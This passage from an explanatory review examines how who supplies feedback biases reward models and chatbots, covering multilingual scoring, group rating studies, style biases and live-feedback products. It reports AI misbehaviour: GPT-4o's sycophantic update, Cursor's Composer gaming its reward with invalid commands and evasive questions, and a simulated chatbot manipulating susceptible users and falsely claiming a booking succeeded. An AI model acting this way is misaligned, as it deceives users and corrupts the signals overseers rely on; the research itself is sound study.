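Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that the models gave higher scores when they were less certain. Languages whose text was harder for the models to predict did get higher scores. Within a single language, however, harder-to-predict answers to chat prompts tended to score lower, and language still affected scores after the researchers accounted for predictability. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the test's translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate. Translation errors could therefore have affected the results, though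 they should normally lower a score.

The researchers warn that a language model could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because they translated the prompt and answer together. If every answer to a Ukrainian prompt is in Ukrainian, they all get the same bonus for their language, so none has an advantage. Subtracting each language's average bonus reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61%. This correction works less well on text that mixes languages, because the developer has to identify the language first.

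### Changing the mix of training data

A more direct way to study coverage is to change the training data while keeping the pretrained model the same. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each of two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, and on both combined. They repeated this with several starting models.

The Skywork data helped more with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while the Tulu data helped more with factual accuracy. For every starting model, training on both gave a higher average score than training on either one alone. This is consistent with each collection filling gaps in the other, but the combined collection's larger size may also have helped. The researchers compared the best training run for each combination, so small differences could be luck.

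For mathematics, the choice of data made no clear difference, but the starting model did. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat those built on a version of Llama ten times as large. A better starting model may therefore help a reward model that is weak at mathematics more than additional ratings from mathematicians would.

High accuracy in these tests doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. When the reward model and the language model came from the same starting point, reward models that scored from 50% to 69% on the test gave similar results. Results were much worse when the starting points differed, or when the reward model was trained only on Skywork data and the language model was trained on Tulu prompts. A reward model trained on one group's requests could therefore score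 well on a general test and still train a chatbot badly for another group.

The mix of languages in the training data also matters. *CroCo* trained models with DPO on pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers were in different languages. Writing the prompt in the preferred answer's language worked best overall. Choosing the prompt's language at random lowered performance in five of seven languages, and using the rejected answer's language lowered performance in six, by up to 4.7 points in French. *mR3* (2025), whose reward model covers 72 languages, says that researchers have rarely studied how to choose multilingual training data.

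*LitBench* (2025) trained small reward models on creative writing preferences collected from Reddit. They outperformed general language models without this training, the best of which chose correctly around 70% of the time. On newly generated stories, people disagreed with a reward model about 40% of the time. Some of the skill carried over to the generated stories, but the model had learned the tastes of Reddit users, and other readers may want something different.

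None of these experiments removes one kind of task from the training data, keeps the total amount of data the same, and tests the reward model on the missing task. A developer could do this with a general set of user ratings, for example by replacing all fiction ratings with code ratings. The drop in accuracy on fiction would measure the coverage gap directly. Repeating the test with several starting models would show how much pretraining can make up for the missing ratings.

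### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one group supplies all the feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, so differences between groups can't arise from people choosing different topics.

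Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe odds, because they come from a type of regression that usually estimates odds. If so, the differences in average ratings would look smaller. People within each group also disagreed with one another, with agreement scores for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

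Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings:

1. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side.
2. They trained a model on each group's ratings with DPO, and repeated this with seven language models.
3. GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness.
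4. The researchers averaged the differences across the seven language models.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

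The gender difference is small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. If each group's effect is proportional to its share of the ratings, cutting women's share from 50% to 31%, their estimated share of Claude's users, would raise toxicity by less than 0.007. However, reinforcement learning could magnify a small difference in reward, and groups may disagree more on other subjects.

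The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. If they found more of the original answers acceptable, training may have changed the model's style less. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect a different standard of emotional awareness from theirs. Those scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but that doesn't show that Black participants would agree with them. The researchers could settle this by asking new raters from each group to judge both models without knowing which was which.

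How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority view, and by 0.039 when they used only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, but that can't explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings of each answer reduced toxicity by 0.229. An average keeps some information about dissenting ratings that a majority vote discards.

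The instructions given to raters can have an even larger effect. In the earlier jailbreak test, a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness favoured harmful answers far more often than one trained on judgements of harmlessness, although the two sets of prompts also differed. Anyone who finds that two reward models reflect different values should check what their raters were asked before comparing who the raters were.

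Because Ali and colleagues used DPO, their experiment doesn't show how a reward model's scores would differ between groups.

### Comparing reward scores with opinion surveys

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tests reward models themselves. It builds on work on language models by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who turned Pew surveys into a question set called OpinionQA and measured how far models' answers were from those of different groups. Elle also cites Ryan and colleagues (2024) on the danger that training a model for an average user flattens the differences between people.

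Elle gave seven openly available reward models the 493 questions in OpinionQA, with each possible survey answer as a response. The scores for a question's answers become percentages through an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / Σ exp(r)

The sum runs over all the possible answers. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

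For questions with ordered answers, such as "a lot", "some" and "none", the distance depends on how far the percentages would have to move along the scale to match. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On questions from PRISM's survey, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). Alignment was highest with people from the American South with less formal education, and was also relatively high with people with incomes below $30,000. It was lower with some religious groups and with people with more extreme political views.

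One would expect a different pattern if educated, well-off chatbot users had shaped the scores, but these models didn't learn from such users' live feedback. The measure itself may also produce the pattern. A reward model with no preference between two answers would give each 50%, which is close to a group that splits 55 to 45 and far from one that splits 90 to 10. Groups with strong shared views would therefore rank low even if the reward model had learned nothing about anyone's opinions. The groups would also rank in much the same order for seven models with weak preferences. Elle could check this by ranking the groups against a model that gives every answer the same score.

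Even a good match would leave the meaning of the scores unclear, because a reward model predicts which response a rater would choose, and a rater may choose a balanced response over one that states their own view. Survey answers are also much shorter than the responses these models learned to score. An audit would be more convincing if people from each group compared full-length answers to the same political questions and researchers then checked which group's choices the reward model predicted best.

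Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a particular group in the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the description. A developer can't assume that describing a user in the prompt will make a reward model score answers as that user would. These are older models, and most of the data come from 2024. Newer generative reward models may respond better to such instructions, but researchers would need to test this.

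The reward models mostly differed in how they answered questions about stereotypes. One never chose "unknown" when that was the right answer, while two others tended to choose it even when the text gave the answer. These errors could come from the pretrained model, the instructions given to raters or the training examples as easily as from the raters' own prejudices.

### Habits of style

A reward model may also appear to share a group's taste when it has only learned a shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make ordinary answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared their majority choice with the models' choices.

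Four reward models trained on Skywork data preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for vague and technical answers but about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical language, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such a modest imbalance and apply it far more consistently than the raters did. However, the three new judges had not made the original labels, so some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes.

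These models learned to score lists higher from a research dataset, without any contribution from heavy users or programmers. The same bias in a company's reward model would therefore be poor evidence that programmers had supplied too much of its feedback. To test this, the company would need to compare programmers' choices with other users' choices on pairs of responses that differ only in format.

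Better tests can separate these habits from real judgement. RM-Bench, as *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, so a model that simply scores elaborate answers higher does badly on them. *RMGAP* (2026) combines four answers in different styles with prompts that call for each one. A reward model that always favours the same style would be right for only about a quarter of those prompts.

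Developers can also correct the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the longer, vaguer or otherwise exaggerated answer was marked as worse, then trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench changed little. Most of the disagreement remained, so either the correction was too weak or the models had learned other biases that it didn't address.

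## Products trained on live user feedback

Some companies say they train their products on their own users' reactions, unlike most reward models in public tests. When such training goes wrong, the users who reacted may have had unusual tastes, or their reactions may have been the same ones most users would have given. Reweighting the feedback or finding different raters would help only in the first case, because only that case involves a skew among users.

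### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of each user and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal was or how much weight the ratings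 had, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, so these ratings may have influenced earlier versions too.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

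Neither account includes information on who clicked the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything. If those people also used the new version more, flattery appealed to more than just the raters. But OpenAI reported only that the A/B test of the new version looked positive, without separate results for each measure.

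OpenAI's explanation is more about how users' reactions change over time than about which users give feedback. Someone might enjoy praise for one idea and be tired of it by the tenth, in which case even ratings from a representative group of users would mislead the company. However, user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days of the full release. The complaints could have come from people who had changed their minds, or from people who disliked the flattery from the start and had rarely rated answers before.

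OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if people's opinions change. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. This could catch problems sooner, but it would rely on volunteers, who may differ from other users even more than ordinary raters do.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has published much more about its experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would return. When the share of answers a person hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Hearts may identify good answers, but people who already like chatbots may also be more likely to leave hearts and to come back.

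Han and colleagues used the reward model to score each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot on its answers to 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users left hearts in Meta's live tests. They suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. If the people who leave hearts have unusual tastes, this rule would favour those tastes at every release.

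Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions, which differed only in the weight given to hearts during training. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
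| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The reported range for the first figure is about 1% to 19%, but the real uncertainty is wider because the calculation treated every prompt as independent, even though one person can leave many hearts. The smaller weight's extra 97 hearts per million prompts could have come from a few enthusiastic users who happened to get that version. The 28% rise is much less likely to be due to chance.

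Reward scores have no fixed zero point, so the 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness that the researchers report mean little. The differences in score are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means a paid annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%.

Training on hearts also made the chatbot more cheerful and roughly halved how often it ended a response with a follow-up question. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely heart.

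Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Most people who leave hearts would probably do the same, so a more representative group of raters would probably have taught the model much the same habit of saying goodbye.

A skew is more plausible for the cheerful tone. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and they increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. If a small group of people seeking companionship left most of the hearts, training may have spread their preferred tone to people who wanted help with practical tasks, such as filling in a tax form. Han and colleagues don't say how many people left hearts or who they were. Meta could compare how often users who had left no hearts before the live test returned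 to each version. If the cheerful version drove these users away while those who had left hearts stayed, the two groups wanted different things.

In another experiment, they took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single ratings was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when only some people choose to react.

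### Coding tools that learn from accepted edits

Programmers using the code editor Cursor give feedback without pressing a rating button. Its Tab feature predicts the next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor uses these decisions to train the feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

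There is no separate reward model. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mainly from removing unwanted ones.

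Everyone who sees a suggestion either accepts or rejects it, so this signal avoids the skew that arises when only some people give ratings. But people who code all day still supply far more events than occasional users. Suppose heavy users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, other users accept it 40% of the time, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. If heavy users supply 60% of the events, the average acceptance rate is 28%, which is high enough for the product to show everyone the suggestion. If they supply 90%, the average falls to 22%, which is too low for the product to show it to anyone.

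A model could avoid some of this by using information about the individual user. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis that found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, filtered its suggestions using 11 pieces of information. One was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, which would partly separate people who accept many suggestions from people who accept few. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't know what Copilot's filter had learned to predict, but their best guess is whether the user would accept a suggestion.

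Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. With such short cycles, the feedback behind each update may come mostly from programmers in countries where it is working hours, although this should largely even out over a day.

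Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward. Both problems came from gaps in the scoring that would have existed whichever programmers used Composer.

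The Cursor posts don't break down users by experience, country or programming language. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues regard learning from "specific populations" as an advantage, because it could help them adapt Composer to one organisation's way of writing code. That makes sense when the people who supply the feedback will also use the model. A beginner using a model shaped by professionals might get edits that professionals would keep but the beginner can't follow. The published measures wouldn't reveal this, because they average over all users.

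### Approval of concerning conversations with Claude

Anthropic's thumbs ratings are evidence of what users approve of, but they are not a documented case of training on user ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions. For example, Claude might agree that someone's colleagues are conspiring against them or write every message they send to a partner.

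Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

To study approval, the researchers drew a separate random sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, stratified by month. They also used this sample to track changes over time, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the risk in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in moderate and severe cases with the share across all rated interactions.

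Users gave the concerning conversations a higher share of thumbs up for all three kinds of risk, and this held across subjects. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or judgement, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret.

Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard for this comparison, because a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which puts it in the concerning group.

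The higher approval could come from who chose to rate. Suppose 60% of people are pleased with their conversations, whether ordinary or concerning. If pleased and displeased people are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, 60% of those ratings will be thumbs up. If pleased people are twice as likely as displeased people to rate concerning conversations, 75% of those ratings will be thumbs up.

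There is also good reason to think that many people like these answers. In the sample of ordinary conversations, when Claude might have been making moral judgements for users, they had nearly always asked for its verdict and rarely pushed back. Most people who ask whether they were right in an argument would probably enjoy hearing yes. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by asking for ratings in a random sample of conversations on the same subjects. Knowing how many people supplied the ratings would also help, but Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it.

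The raters may also have changed over time. Concerning conversations became more common in the rated sample, especially from around June 2025, even within the subjects where they were already most common. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say users may have grown more comfortable disclosing problems, or the people giving feedback may have become more vulnerable on average. As Claude improved, users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make concerning conversations a larger share of the ratings.

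The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour concerning answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how common concerning answers were. The pattern in users' ratings therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to a reward model with broader training, but this one did little to discourage concerning answers.

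### A simulation with a few susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a company repeatedly trained a chatbot on users' ratings. Language models played the users, so no real person received harmful advice. The main chatbot was a small Llama model that already had safety training, and it learned from positive and negative ratings without a reward model.

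In one set of conversations, users sought emotional support. The researchers made a small share of them susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when those details didn't explicitly describe the user as gullible.

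This result didn't depend on susceptible users rating more often than others. Counting each person equally would have left the chatbot with the same incentive. If the chatbot hadn't been able to tell the groups apart, the ratings of the 98% would have outweighed those of the 2%. Aggregation bias usually harms minorities by ignoring their preferences, but here averaging across the groups would have protected susceptible users from the effects of their own ratings.

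Another set of conversations illustrates the other explanation. The chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Training taught the chatbot to claim success, because users rated that higher than an error message. Almost anyone would rate a booking highly if they believed it had gone through, so a more representative group of raters wouldn't help. The company would need to check whether the booking existed.

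Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even at up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking test the resulting chatbot talked users out of travelling instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible.

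The simulation doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, or whether a large company's other safeguards would stop a chatbot from learning to give it. But it identifies a risk that is greater with users' ratings than with most paid annotation. Annotators usually judge conversations that someone else wrote, so the prompts contain no information about the annotator, and a model can only learn what works on annotators in general. Users rate answers to their own prompts, which can reveal what that particular person will reward.
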